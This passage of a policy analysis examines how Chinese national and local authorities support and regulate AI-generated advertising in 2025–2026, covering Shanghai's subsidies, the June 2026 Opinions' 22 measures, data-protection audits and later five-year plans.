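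Much of this money was already available to advertising companies. On 28 July 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission had published *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*, which offered support to AI users in any industry. Both documents set the same rates and limits for installing models, buying data, building model examples and supplying new software. The July measures also came with a budget of 600 million yuan for compute, 300 million for models and 100 million for data. The advertising measures mainly restated the existing support for advertising companies, and added the grant for AI agents and some encouragement to districts.

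The advertising measures mention only private deployment, which means running the model on systems that the company controls. The July measures also subsidise the use of a model over the internet, where the customer pays for each request. A small studio is more likely to pay by request, so the July measures would suit it better.

Labels on AI content are least reliable under private deployment, yet the regulator offered to pay up to half the cost of a privately deployed system without requiring it to add labels. The regulator also offered support for AI tools that check advertisements for legal problems, which could reduce violations if companies use them before publication.

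### What a company could receive

Suppose an advertising company in Shanghai spends 16 million yuan in a year on a system that writes and illustrates advertisements. The company installs a third-party model, buys examples of good advertisements to train it, and rents processors.

| Expense | Cost | Rate | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private deployment of the model | 6 million yuan | 50% | 3 million yuan |
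| Data | 2 million yuan | 30% | 0.6 million yuan |
| Compute | 8 million yuan | 30% | 2.4 million yuan |
| Total | 16 million yuan | | 6 million yuan |

Each subsidy is below its limit, so the company could recover up to 37.5% of its spending. It could receive less because every rate is a maximum and the compute subsidy in the advertising measures depends on the district.

The actual payment would probably be a little lower. In April 2026 the economy and informatization commission invited applications for compute, model and data subsidies, and its notice names advertising as one of the key industries. Companies that can reclaim value-added tax must exclude it from their claim. If the 16 million yuan includes tax at 6%, the subsidy falls from 6 million yuan to about 5.66 million. The compute subsidy covers processors but not storage or networking.

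Applicants also need detailed records. The commission's sample form for compute lists each training job with its start and end times to the second, and compares the processors rented with those used. In the sample, a company rents 128 processors for 90 days and uses 88.46% of the time it paid for. Applicants must keep the original logs ready for inspection and provide an audit report. A large agency can manage this, but the paperwork could deter a five-person studio with a small claim.

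### Combining the subsidies

The September measures do not specify whether a company may take several subsidies at once. The closest rule is in the commission's 2026 notice, which bars projects that have received other subsidies from the city budget and requires applicants to promise that the particular expense has not received city money through another channel.

The promise about expenses suggests that the company can claim for the model, the data and the compute separately, since these are separate expenses. The July measures support this reading because they offer qualifying innovative companies in Shanghai's "AI towns", areas set aside for AI businesses, up to 1 million yuan of each subsidy, so the city does not treat the three as alternatives. The total of 6 million yuan is therefore plausible, although an official could read the condition on projects more strictly.

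The company could not also receive the grant for AI agents for the same project. That grant comes from the city's fund for service industries, and the fund's advertising rules, which Shanghai issued in May 2025, exclude projects that already have city money.

Despite its headline figure of 12 million yuan, the fund may pay the company in the example no more than the three separate subsidies would. The city normally contributes up to 6 million yuan to a major project, and the district adds its own share. The regulator's official explanation of the rules defines a major project as one with a total investment of at least 30 million yuan. Projects of at least 10 million yuan can receive 20% from the city, up to 3 million. If the assessors accepted all 16 million yuan in the example as investment, the city would pay 3 million. If the district matched that, the company would receive 6 million yuan,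 the same as from the separate subsidies.

The conditions in the 2026 notice refer only to the city budget, so a district could perhaps pay another 30% of the compute bill on top of the city's 30%. That would raise the total in the example to 8.4 million yuan. Whether any district does so depends on its own rules.

### What Shanghai had paid, and for what

Shanghai's advertising fund had supported 45 projects with 98.85 million yuan by March 2026, an average of 2.2 million yuan each, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils policies to boost digital advertising industry* (2026). The largest grant was 12 million yuan, twice the normal limit on the city's share, so probably either the total includes district money or the city made an exception.

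The city had "allocated" this money, but companies may not have received it all. Under the fund's rules, the first payment is normally at most 40% of the grant, and the rest follows when the finished project passes inspection, so companies have to finance the remaining work themselves until then. If that applied to every grant, companies would have received about 40 million yuan before completing their projects.

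The fund supports all kinds of advertising projects, including contests, industrial parks and research. The city government counted 34 AI-related projects that received support in 2025, among them creative AI agents, software for placing advertisements and digital humans. It did not report how much money these projects received.

Districts have to send their applications to the city regulator by 15 August each year. If they met that deadline in 2025, companies had applied for the grants three weeks before the regulator issued the September measures, so it would also be a mistake to credit the measures with these projects.

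The other AI subsidies were slower to reach advertising companies. In a reply dated 30 April 2026 to a member of the city's legislature, Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监管局) still described subsidies for compute, data and models as a "next step" that it would arrange with the economy and informatization commission. The commission called for applications the same day and accepted the first ones from 8 to 27 May. Advertising companies could have applied under the general AI scheme before then, but the regulator did not report that any had.

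Loans reached far more companies than grants did. By the end of March 2026, 883 companies had borrowed 4.232 billion yuan through a product designed for digital advertising, an average of about 4.8 million yuan each. Companies have to repay this money, and many might have borrowed from a bank anyway. Interest subsidies were very small. By the end of 2025, nine advertising companies had received a total of 390,200 yuan under a wider scheme for cultural businesses.

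Neither the regulator's reply nor the city government's announcement includes results such as lower costs, additional sales or new jobs at the supported companies. Officials should have some of this information, because the fund's rules require annual reports from districts and allow later evaluations. The public evidence so far shows that Shanghai gave out money and banks made loans, but it does not show that either improved AI advertising or made it more common.

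The growth of the city's advertising revenue does not fill this gap. Revenue rose 12.8% in 2025, but it had already grown 10.7% in the first seven months, before the September measures, according to GMT8 Press' *In the first seven months, Shanghai's advertising industry revenue reached 220 billion* (2025). The grants also equaled only 0.024% of the year's revenue of 410.8 billion yuan.

The revenue figures are inconsistent. 钱 gives the 2024 total as 335.1 billion yuan, which would put 2025 growth at 22.6%, but the official growth rate of 12.8% implies a 2024 total of about 364 billion. The regulator may have revised the earlier figure or changed which companies it counts. Either change would affect the total far more than the grants plausibly could.

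### Nanjing and Gansu

Nanjing's Jiangbei New Area, a development zone, adopted its own measures for digital advertising on 27 November 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026 and run for three years. Gansu's provincial opinions, issued on 9 May 2025, encourage traditional media companies to use AI-generated content and algorithms to place advertisements, but do not commit a specific amount of funding.

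| | Shanghai | Nanjing Jiangbei | Gansu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Up to 30%, 20 million yuan a year, where the district agrees | Up to 50%, 3 million yuan a year | No amount |
| Installing an outside model | Up to 50%, 5 million yuan | No specific subsidy | No amount |
| Developing AI | Up to 12 million yuan for an AI agent | Up to 5 million yuan for the company's own model | No amount |
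| Purchased data | Up to 30%, 5 million yuan | No specific subsidy | No amount |
| Overlapping support | No second payment from the city for the same project or expense | The company receives only the higher amount | Not addressed |

Jiangbei is the better place for a company that mainly needs a moderate amount of compute. The company in the example would receive 3 million yuan towards its 8 million yuan compute bill there, compared with 2.4 million in Shanghai. Shanghai pays more once the bill exceeds 10 million yuan a year. It also offers more to a company that wants to adapt someone else's model, as most advertising companies probably do.

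Jiangbei's most valuable help may be its full refund of the cultural construction fee, which is unrelated to AI. Before reductions, the fee is 3% of certain advertising revenue, so it matters more than cheap compute to a media company with high revenue and little software. Shanghai halves the fee, the most that national rules allow, and its regulator has repeatedly asked SAMR and other national bodies to let local governments cut it further.

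Jiangbei also pays companies for growing. Once a company's annual revenue has reached 20 million yuan, it can receive 1% of each year's increase, up to 2 million yuan. A rise from 50 million to 80 million yuan would bring 300,000 yuan. The company could earn this by selling more advertising, or by issuing invoices from its Nanjing office instead of another city. The second method would add to Jiangbei's statistics without expanding the national industry. The zone also planned an investment fund of at least 500 million yuan for digital advertising. That is five times what Shanghai's fund had awarded by March 2026, but it is the fund's planned size rather than money companies have received.

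Gansu relied on existing bank loans and tax relief. This costs the province less, but advertising companies there had no dedicated advertising subsidy to help them rent processors. Local support tends to widen the regional gap that SAMR gave as a reason for the Opinions, because the places with the largest advertising industries can also afford the largest subsidies. The Opinions largely preserve this pattern by directing companies to existing funds. Shanghai issued a further growth plan in August 2026.

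## June 2026: what the Opinions say

The six agencies' Opinions contain 22 measures in six parts. The China News Service text mentions artificial intelligence (人工智能) four times, once each in measures 4, 5, 6 and 16. The first three promote its use, while measure 16 concerns illegal advertisements made with it. SAMR's advertising plan for 2021 to 2025 only listed AI alongside other technologies, whereas measure 6 sets out a type of advertising based on it.

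| Part | Measures | Subject | Measures that name AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 to 4 | Regions, clusters, large and small companies | 4 |
| Two | 5 to 7 | Research, digital intelligent advertising, older media | 5, 6 |
| Three | 8 to 11 | Brands, consumption, other industries, culture | None |
| Four | 12 to 14 | Expansion abroad and foreign partners | None |
| Five | 15 to 19 | Rules, enforcement, data protection, standards, self-regulation | 16 |
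| Six | 20 to 22 | Finance, training, coordination | None |

### Regions, clusters and small firms

Under measure 1, eastern cities are to build innovation corridors for digital advertising and international service centres. The central provinces get regional operating centres and centres for processing advertising data. The west gets multilingual platforms aimed at Central Asia and Southeast Asia, and the north-east is to improve advertising for its existing industries. In measure 2, the agencies support alliances within five large regions, such as the Yangtze delta. The advertising parks in each region would share information and recognise one another's standards.

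This is an odd answer to SAMR's complaint about uneven development. The east keeps the research and the international business, which is probably the most profitable work. Specialisation may help poorer provinces grow, but it gives them no obvious way to catch up.

Measure 3 contains the only sum of money in the text. The agencies support digital advertising clusters on the scale of 100 billion yuan (千亿元级) in the east, clusters built on training and technology in the centre, and digital infrastructure in the west. If a cluster's size means its annual advertising revenue, 100 billion yuan is about 5% of the national total and just under a quarter of what Shanghai earned in 2025, so Shanghai could already claim to have such a cluster. The agencies do not define a cluster's boundaries or set a date.

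Measure 4 of the Opinions calls for a few leading companies that can compete internationally, more small firms officially recognised as specialised and innovative (专精特新), and small firms that focus on a niche. It also encourages platforms, companies that dominate a supply chain, and AI laboratories to give small digital advertising firms open-source technology, compute and shared hardware.

Platforms already have a commercial reason to do some of this, because a studio that makes its videos with a platform's free tool will probably also buy advertising slots there. An open model that the studio can download and use anywhere is worth more to the studio but less to the platform. Measure 4 sets no price, quantity or reward, so a platform can meet it with the tool it already gives away.

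The list of things to share does not include data. Small firms have too few visitors to learn which image sells best. Platforms can learn this from their own traffic, but the agencies do not ask them to share what they learn.

Open models also complicate labelling, because a studio that runs one itself has no duty to label a video when making it. If measure 4 works, more studios will run open models themselves, and viewers will depend more on what those studios declare when they upload their videos.

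### Research, datasets and compute

Measure 5 lists AI last of four technologies, after big data, blockchain and the internet of things (ordinary objects connected to a network). The agencies promise more support from national science and technology programmes but give no amount, and they want companies to develop software and hardware for designing advertisements and measuring their effect. They also want data collection, real-time analysis and "intelligent generation" (智能生成) to develop together. Large platforms already combine the three when they use clicks to train the software that makes the next images, so the agencies are mostly endorsing existing practice.

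Better measurement could matter more to a small advertiser. The platform usually sells the slot, decides who sees the advertisement and reports how many people clicked. An advertiser with an independent tool could check that report.

Measure 6 is the centre of the AI policy. Digital intelligent advertising is to use "high-quality datasets" that cover users' behaviour, consumer preferences and "media touchpoints" (the places where they come across a brand). For the skin-cream company, a useful record would connect someone's viewing (three videos about dry skin), a purchase (a moisturiser in March) and the touchpoints (a short video on Monday, a search result on Thursday). Usually no single company holds all of this. The video app has the viewing history, the shopping site has the purchase record, and the skin-care company has the complaints.

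The National Data Administration, one of the six signatories, also issued a plan in June for building high-quality datasets across industries, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026). One of the plan's aims is to ease bottlenecks in annotation, the labelling of data so that a model can learn from it. Measure 6 looks like the advertising version of this policy.

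The agencies are vaguer about compute. They encourage advertising platforms and outside technology suppliers to "make good use of" (用好) computing facilities, so that companies have enough processing power to make and place advertisements. They do not offer to build computing centres or help pay for their use. Shanghai's 2025 measures, by contrast, state what share of the rent a district may cover.

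Measure 7 deals with older media. Newspapers and broadcasters are to digitise their advertising, and state news organisations that turn their advertising departments into companies can use the existing support for doing so. The agencies also want outdoor advertising to become digital, intelligent and suited to its surroundings.

An intelligent billboard may simply advertise umbrellas when it rains, but one that uses a camera to guess the age and sex of passers-by may fall under Article 26 of the Personal Information Protection Law. That article allows operators to install cameras in public places only where public security requires it. They may not use the identifiable images for anything else without each person's separate consent, which an advertising company could hardly get from people walking past. The company might argue that its software never stores or identifies a face, but measure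 7 gives it no exemption if a regulator disagrees.

### Other industries, culture and foreign markets

The agencies do not mention AI in parts three and four, though some of these measures depend on it in practice. In measure 8, they want advertising companies to take part in developing, producing and distributing products as well as promoting them, so that Chinese manufacturers build recognised brands. Measure 9 is meant to increase consumer spending. The agencies want advertising to reach counties and villages and to be matched more efficiently to its target customers, which on a Chinese platform means better prediction models. They also want immersive shopping experiences and advertising for new shops and product launches.

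Measure 9 also promotes "health consumption". Sellers in this market used an invented healer to sell pain patches and a fake news presenter to sell fish oil. The agencies include no warning in this measure and address the problem in part five instead.

In measure 10, "advertising plus" (广告+) means using advertising to help other industries, from raw materials and electronics to farm produce, tourism and services. Xinhua gave the idea its own paragraph in its first report, but the measure includes no programme or project that would show whether it had worked. Measure 11 covers culture, including the orientation of advertisements, incentives for creative work and better public-interest advertising.

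Measures 12 to 14 support Chinese advertising companies abroad and foreign partners in China. Companies are to use international media platforms and adapt advertisements to other languages and cultures, a task well suited to language models. The agencies welcome foreign designers, technology and festivals, and plan a list of good overseas advertising agents. Measure 14 has officials guide banks to make cross-border payments easier, and measure 20 encourages lending to the whole industry. GALA reads the text as promising better bank financing for work with foreign partners, which goes further than the wording does.

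### Finance, training and coordination

Part six is short and provides no new funding. In measure 20, the agencies rely on existing culture and technology funds, within the limits of those funds' rules and size, as SAMR relied on existing support in its 2025 guide.

The most helpful part of Measure 20 could be its call for better loans against unpaid invoices. Suppose an advertising firm pays a platform 2 million yuan in May for ad slots, and its client pays the firm in August. The firm has to cover that money for three months. If a bank accepts the client's debt as security, the firm can borrow even if it owns no building or machinery. The agencies also want banks to accept intellectual property as security, but a bank may struggle to value a studio's software.

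Measure 21 supports training through university and vocational courses, work placements, new occupational standards and a national skills campaign. Cities may publish lists of scarce advertising specialists and help these specialists with residence permits, housing and jobs for their spouses. This part of the Opinions doesn't mention AI either, although an industry told to use more AI will need people who can check its output.

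The agencies use 要 ("must" or "should") as an instruction only in Measure 22, on coordination, where they address government departments, not companies.

### Which rules the agencies want to change

Measure 15 lists two sets of rules for revision, those on the official review of advertisements for medicines, medical devices, health food and special medical food, and those on public-interest advertising. The agencies also say regulators should improve the rules for "new business forms and models". These presumably include AI-generated advertising, but the agencies don't name it or set a deadline. According to 戴, SAMR was still promising in November 2026 to speed up revisions.

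The review rules matter for AI because every changed version of a medicine advertisement needs its own approval. SAMR was rethinking this system before the Opinions, and in *2025年全国广告监管工作要点* it planned to test reviews of medical-device advertisements that cross provincial borders and to explore handling different categories of advertisement differently. A risk-based system could approve a new background quickly and keep the full review for a new claim, which would suit companies that produce versions with AI. Measure 15 does not indicate whether the revised rules will do this.

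The agencies also encourage local legislation, which could have results sooner. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a provincial legislature can create fines, including for acts that national law bans without attaching a penalty. The national labelling measures set no fine for an uploader who hides the use of AI in an advertisement, but a province could in principle add one. Its rule would have limited reach online, because the advertiser could move its business registration elsewhere.

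In the rest of measure 15, the agencies ask for more capacity to monitor advertisements, clearer responsibilities and better use of the monitoring data. SAMR had wanted its own national monitoring system by the end of 2025.

### Stricter enforcement, with an exception for small mistakes

In measure 16, the agencies call for stricter supervision of three kinds of illegal advertising: citation advertisements, livestream selling and AI-generated advertisements. SAMR was already working on all three through the citation guide of 3 June, the livestream rules and the April campaign, whose tasks LexisNexis lists. Regulators are also to publicise serious cases more and cooperate across departments.

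The phrase for the AI category is 人工智能生成式违法广告, in which "illegal" (违法) describes the advertisement. A truthful video does not fall under measure 16 just because a model made it. An inspector still has to find a false claim, a banned word or some other violation.

Under the same measure, the agencies also want officials to follow proper procedures when dealing with companies, give more advice on compliance, and improve the system that exempts minor advertising violations from punishment if the company corrects them in time. The exemption comes from Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law, which bars officials from punishing a violation that is minor, promptly corrected and harmless. It also allows them to spare a first offender who causes little harm and corrects the problem in time.

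If a small shop's AI tool writes "best moisturiser" in a caption that forty people see, the fine can drop from at least 200,000 yuan to zero, provided the shop removes the caption in time and nobody has been harmed. An ad in which an AI-generated dermatologist promises to cure eczema should not qualify for this reduction, since a buyer might stop using a medicine that works.

AI makes it harder to judge whether a violation is "minor". Suppose a tool puts "best" into 1,000 versions of the caption and each gets forty views. Each version does little harm on its own, but together they show the claim 40,000 times. An inspector who sees only one version may be more lenient than one who sees the whole set. Shanghai's market regulator offered one way to draw the line in its December 2025 guidance on platforms. The guidance calls for strict supervision of advertisements that affect health, property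 or orientation, and an "inclusive and prudent" approach to new kinds of business. Under that test, an advertisement's subject matters more than the software used to make it.

### Personal data: grading, exports and audits

Measure 17 is the most detailed of the control measures. Companies are to grade their data by sensitivity, protect it from collection to deletion, follow the rules on sending it abroad, handle complaints and carry out audits. The agencies address advertising companies, media platforms and "monitoring bodies" (监测机构), a term that would cover firms that measure advertisements. Including these firms makes sense because they can see the same person's behaviour on many sites.

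Most of these duties already existed. Under the Data Security Law, the state grades data by the harm that misuse or a leak could do, and the national standard has three levels: general, important and core. Ordinary advertising data is mostly general. But a company holding personal information on more than 10 million people must meet some of the duties for important data, such as naming a person and an office responsible for security.

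The Cyberspace Administration's 2024 rules on data flows determine what happens when a company sends personal data out of China. The requirements depend on how many people's data it has sent since 1 January of that year:

- For fewer than 100,000 people and no sensitive data, it needs no special procedure.
- For 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000, it needs a standard contract with the recipient or a certificate.
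- Above either limit, it needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration.

A French cosmetics group that sends 150,000 Chinese customers' purchase histories to its head office would therefore need the contract or the certificate. If it tags 12,000 of those customers as having eczema, it would probably need the full assessment, because medical information is sensitive.

A compliance audit checks whether a company handles personal information legally. Article 54 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires regular audits but does not specify how often. The Cyberspace Administration addressed the frequency of audits in its audit measures (个人信息保护合规审计管理办法, 2025), in force since 1 May 2025. Their requirements depend mainly on how many people's data the company holds.

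| Example | People in its data | What the audit measures require |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-care company | 200,000 | Regular audits at an interval the company chooses |
| Advertising firm | 3 million | The same, plus a named person in charge of data protection and audits |
| Video app | 400 million | An audit at least every two years; for an important platform, also supervision by a mostly external body |

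Separate rules on minors require companies that handle children's data to do a yearly audit of how they handle it, which affects advertisers of toys and games.

A company may do a routine audit itself or hire a specialist. Under the Cyberspace Administration's guidelines, the auditor must check, among other things, the legal ground for using the data, the handling of sensitive information and any automated decisions. For targeted advertising, the auditor must also check whether users have a convenient way to refuse. The skin-care company's auditor would also ask where the company got its list of people interested in eczema and whether those people had agreed to its use.

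An authority can order an outside audit if it finds serious risks, if the company's practices may harm many people, or if a leak affects at least 1 million people (100,000 if the data is sensitive). The company pays for the audit, submits the report, corrects the problems and reports on the corrections within 15 working days of finishing them. Ordered audits are the most likely to cause a company trouble, because the authority reads the report. A company that does its own routine audit has an interest in finding little wrong.

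In measure 17, the agencies ask officials to guide companies in conducting audits "as required" (按要求), so the audit thresholds and intervals stay the same. They also encourage companies to obtain voluntary certificates for data security and personal information protection.

### Standards and platform responsibility

In Measure 18, the agencies call for a technical body to write advertising standards, including standards for internal controls and for measuring an advertisement's effect. A standard on internal controls could matter for AI because it could specify how much checking of AI-made versions is enough, for example a human check of every health claim and of one in fifty other captions. The standard would normally be voluntary, but a company that followed it would find it easier to show an inspector that it was not at fault. The measure also encourages leading companies to help write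 international standards. Large platforms would benefit if standards assumed that every firm had software and staff like theirs.

The Opinions mention platform responsibility in measure 19, which is mainly about industry associations, training and public supervision. They ask platforms to take their responsibilities seriously but list no specific tasks, so the tasks SAMR set in April are more useful to a platform's lawyer.

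### What is missing

Four things that a reader might expect from a national policy on AI advertising are absent from the 22 measures.

| Missing item | Closest wording in the Opinions | Where such a provision exists |
|---|---|---|
| A new labelling duty | None; the word for a label (标识) does not appear | The 2025 labelling measures and the livestream rules |
| A dated target | A cluster on the scale of 100 billion yuan, with no date | The national advertising plan for 2026 to 2030 |
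| A budget | Support from existing funds | Local schemes such as Shanghai's |
| A penalty | An exemption from penalties for minor violations | The Advertising Law and the livestream rules |

The Opinions do not mention labels on AI content, but advertisers' labeling obligations are unchanged. Article 2 of the Internet Advertising Measures requires online advertising to show any information that other rules or mandatory standards require companies to show, including labels on AI content.

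The Opinions probably set no growth target with a date, though the China News Service copy begins directly with part one and may omit an introduction. Chinese policy documents often open with general aims, and the planning commission and other departments used the opening of their 2024 opinions on the data industry to set a target of more than 15% average annual growth to 2029. However, Xinhua, CCTV News and the Economic Information Daily reported no growth target in the Opinions, and journalists would be unlikely to leave one out. A target came in October, when SAMR and six other authorities set average growth of about 10% a year in the new five-year plan, according to China Daily's *China unveils 2026-30 advertising industry plan, targets around 10% annual growth* (2026).

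The agencies also do not assign individual measures to named departments, unlike Gansu's government in its own opinions. No specific department has to provide the compute in measure 6 or the research money in measure 5.

### How outsiders read the text

English-language readers interpreted the Opinions quite differently. The consultancy Trivium China describes a plan to use AI to upgrade the industry, centred on digital intelligent advertising. Measures 5 and 6 support this reading, as does the official publicity. AI is the last of four technologies listed in measure 5, but the only one named in the summary that CCTV News carried on 23 June. That summary mentions neither illegal AI-generated advertisements nor data protection, and Xinhua's report of 8 June leaves out the control measures.

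Trivium's reading is too narrow as a description of the whole document, because only three of the 22 measures promote AI. The Opinions could offer more to a company that makes printed brochures for farm produce than to one that builds language models.

MLex's *China seeks to boost AI-powered advertising with tighter regulatory guardrails* (2026) describes an attempt to balance wider use of AI with closer oversight of AI-generated content and stronger protection of personal data. This description draws support from measures 16 and 17, where the agencies use 加大 ("increase") for supervision, publicity about serious violations and data protection. But measure 16 concerns illegal advertisements, a smaller category than AI-generated content. "Tighter" is fair if it means that inspectors should enforce the rules more vigorously, but the rules themselves are as strict as before.

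GALA's lawyers conclude that the authorities "will not be reflexively suspicious of AI" in advertising and may even support new uses. Measures 4 to 6 support this conclusion, and measure 16 is consistent with it because it targets illegality, not the use of AI. The lawyers also say, correctly, that the Opinions relax none of the existing AI rules. Small advertisers who break the Advertising Law with an AI tool could still benefit if officials apply the existing exemption for minor violations more often, but so could those who write their captions without AI.

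The lawyers are less precise on one point, listing western infrastructure, brand building and expansion abroad among the ways the agencies want AI adopted, although the measures on those subjects do not mention AI. But they give sound practical advice, telling advertisers to be careful with AI-made content, labelling, livestreams, profiling and the use of personal information for targeting. Of the three readings, theirs is the most useful to a company deciding what to do next.

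### Using people's data and protecting it

Measure 6 and measure 17 are in tension. In measure 6, the agencies want datasets on what people do, what they like and where they see advertisements. Adding detail and connecting more sources makes such a dataset more valuable but also more intrusive. Under Article 6 of the Personal Information Protection Law, however, a company needs a clear purpose and may collect only the minimum that the purpose requires, so the possibility of improving a future advertisement is a poor justification for keeping a record of what someone has read about eczema.

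There is a good case that the two measures fit together. Much of what an advertiser wants to know concerns groups, so it needs good data but not a file on each customer. Suppose the skin-care company wants to find out whether its video sells cream. The app shows the video to 10,000 randomly chosen users and withholds it from another 10,000. A secure system matches both groups with the shop's sales and releases only the totals, which are 150 buyers in the first group and 100 in the second. The company learns that the video led to about 50 extra sales, and its staff never see who bought what.

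Clear rules can also make companies more willing to share data. A shopping site that fears a fine of up to 5% of its turnover will not share its sales records. If it can use grading, certificates and audits to work out what it may safely release, the dataset in measure 6 becomes easier to build. This may be why the Cyberspace Administration and the National Data Administration could sign the same document.

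People can also refuse targeting without eliminating its value. In the earlier example of two groups with different tastes, showing each group the image it preferred raised expected revenue per thousand views from 40 yuan to 60. If 30% of users turn targeting off, the platform earns 40 yuan per thousand views from them and 60 from the rest, an average of 54. The platform keeps 14 of the 20 yuan that targeting added.

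The case is weaker when the platform has to choose an advertisement for one person. A company can learn from totals which video works for dry skin, but the platform needs a user's own record to find out whether that user has dry skin. Replacing names with codes does not solve the problem, because the law still treats coded data as personal information if someone can trace it back to a person with additional data. The law exempts data only when nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. Even the secure matching in the experiment needs a legal ground, normally consent, because the system handles individual records before it produces the totals.

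Where measures 6 and 17 conflict, measure 17 has the stronger legal position because it is backed by binding laws, while measure 6 is only encouragement. But platforms have a stronger commercial incentive to follow measure 6, since they benefit from more detailed data in every auction, whereas they may be audited only once every two years, and possibly by their own staff. How well the agencies can achieve both aims will depend largely on whether regulators order outside audits of large advertising platforms, which the Opinions do not commit them to do.

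## July to December 2026: carrying out the Opinions and enforcing the rules

Officials responded to the Opinions mainly by writing more plans. Tianjin and Shanghai issued three-year plans for their advertising industries in the summer of 2026, and SAMR and six other authorities published a five-year national plan in October. Inspectors continued to apply the older laws. They closed cases faster in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, but few of the published cases involved AI.

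### Shanghai's plan for 2026 to 2028

Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监管局) signed its plan on 24 August 2026. Parts of it follow the Opinions almost word for word. The passage on new kinds of advertising repeats measure 6's phrase about being guided by data and practical uses, and copies a line from measure 5 on low-carbon technology. Measure 6 encourages technology suppliers to make good use of compute, and the plan adds models and training text.

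The plan is more specific than the Opinions about what to do with AI:

- develop 50 specialised AI agents for advertising by 2028;
- set up a public service platform and a testing base where small firms can get technical help;
- try out advertising in chatbots, AI search engines, cars and personal devices;
- add university courses on AI and advertising, and vocational tests in skills such as making advertisements with AI;
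- build an AI agent that monitors advertisements for violations, and study how the law applies to generated ones.

The target of 50 agents looks modest, because the city's advertising fund had already supported 34 AI-related projects in 2025. The regulator does not define an agent for this purpose, so a simple caption-writing tool might count. The regulator wants street screens that adapt to the flow of people, which could raise privacy concerns about cameras in public places. The plan does not mention labels on AI content.

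In its plan, the regulator promises no new money. It refers companies to four existing funds, for services, culture, trade in services and investment abroad, and to bank loans it had already arranged. It also promises affordable compute for advertising models, but gives no price or quantity. The services fund already favoured AI before the Opinions. 上海市市场监管局's *上海市服务业发展引导资金支持广告方向申报指南（2026—2027年）* (2026), an application guide dated 17 April from the regulator and two other city departments, gives priority to projects that use AI to improve advertising. Districts normally have to submit applications by 15 August, nine days before the regulator signed the plan. If that deadline applied in 2026, the plan cannot affect which projects apply until 2027.

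In its April reply to a city legislator, 上海市市场监管局 said it would press platforms to give smaller advertising firms more support with data and traffic, but the August plan does not include this task.

### How ambitious the growth targets are

Shanghai's regulator wants advertising revenue to exceed 480 billion yuan by 2028. Revenue grew 12.8% to 410.8 billion yuan in 2025, so reaching the target requires growth of only about 5.3% a year. At the 2025 growth rate, revenue would reach about 463 billion yuan in 2026 and 523 billion in 2027, meeting the target a year early.

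Tianjin is aiming for much faster growth. In July, the city government's general office published a plan for revenue to grow by at least 15% a year and exceed 50 billion yuan by the end of 2028, according to a summary in the Securities Times. Reaching 50 billion yuan with growth of exactly 15% a year would imply revenue of about 33 billion yuan in 2025, less than a tenth of Shanghai's revenue.

| Plan | Revenue target | Growth needed each year |
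|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, to 2028 | More than 480 billion yuan | About 5.3% |
| Tianjin, to 2028 | More than 50 billion yuan | At least 15% |
| National, to 2030 | None given; 10% growth would bring about 3.3 trillion yuan | About 10% |

If national revenue grew by 10% a year and Shanghai only just met its target, the city's share would fall from about 20% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2028. That would reduce the regional imbalance SAMR complained about, although Shanghai's regulator probably chose a low figure to be sure of reaching it. Officials also have reason to be careful. In their Xinhua report on the national plan, 戴 and 赵 list weak domestic demand as a source of considerable pressure on small advertising companies.

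Shanghai's regulator also intends to "optimise" how it counts digital advertising. A broader definition could raise reported revenue even if no company sells more, so anyone checking the target in 2028 will need to know whether the definition has changed.

### The national plan for 2026 to 2030

SAMR announced the national advertising plan on 20 October 2026. Its target of about 10% average annual growth is well below the 16.8% of the previous five years. 王 (2026) reported in the Economic Information Daily article *广告产业“十五五”规划出炉* that the authorities also want about ten internationally competitive advertising companies by 2030.

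Only three of the six agencies behind the Opinions signed the five-year plan for the advertising industry: SAMR, the Cyberspace Administration and the broadcasting regulator. The other four signatories were the ministries of culture and tourism, education, public security and commerce, according to SAMR's announcement, which 中国科技网 reprinted in *七部门联合印发《广告产业发展“十五五”规划》* (2026). The planning commission, the industry ministry and the National Data Administration, which have the most influence over compute and data, did not sign. They still have their commitments under the Opinions, but SAMR cannot use the five-year plan to hold them to anything more.

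The addition of the Ministry of Public Security fits a new emphasis on crime. The plan calls for closer links between administrative enforcement and criminal prosecution, and for joint sanctions by several departments. Regulators already refer serious cases to the police. In April 2026, the regulator in Jingdezhen referred a livestream seller who had passed off modern imitations as antiques.

In measure 16 of the Opinions, the agencies call for stricter supervision of illegal AI-generated advertisements, while in the plan they want to "regulate the development" (规范发展) of AI-generated advertising in general, including truthful advertisements. The plan's instruction is broader but softer, and like the Opinions it creates no duty that an inspector could enforce. The plan also calls for closer supervision of platforms' data, algorithms, traffic and rules, which is more precise than measure 19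 of the Opinions.

The plan encourages companies to develop AI agents for the advertising industry and "lightweight" versions of large models, which would suit studios that cannot rent many processors. 王 quotes an unattributed industry view that small agencies will survive the coming shake-out only if such tools cut their creative and placement costs. This is plausible, but cheap tools also let an agency's customers make their own advertisements, and the lost business could outweigh the savings.

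### The promised rules and standards

By late autumn, the agencies had repeated several of the Opinions' promises without announcing that they had kept them. The plan calls for faster revision of the Advertising Regulations (广告管理条例), which the State Council issued in 1987. Measure 15 of the Opinions does not name these regulations. The State Council can create fines in an administrative regulation, so a revised text could include a duty for AI-generated advertisements and a penalty for ignoring it. 王 does not report any AI content in the planned revision, which was still unfinished in November.

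The authorities rely on short guides for inspectors, each on a narrow problem, to get quicker results. These guides can settle how an existing article applies to AI, but they cannot add an offence. SAMR's June guide, for example, made advertisers responsible for proving AI-generated figures.

Measure 18 promised a technical body to write advertising standards. Four months later, SAMR's announcement of the plan promised to "actively advance" a system of standards but did not mention a body. The first standards may come from Shanghai, where the regulator supports companies and trade associations in writing their own for generative AI advertising. These could later become national standards. The firms that know the technology best would then write the first rules on how carefully to check its output, and they have an interest in keeping the cost of those checks low.

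### Advertisements inside chatbots

Shanghai's regulator lists "AI dialogue advertisements" (AI对话广告) and advertisements in generative search engines among the new businesses it wants to encourage. Neither the China News Service text of the Opinions nor the press accounts of the national plan mention advertising in chatbots, so a company that tries such advertising in Shanghai has to rely on the general rules.

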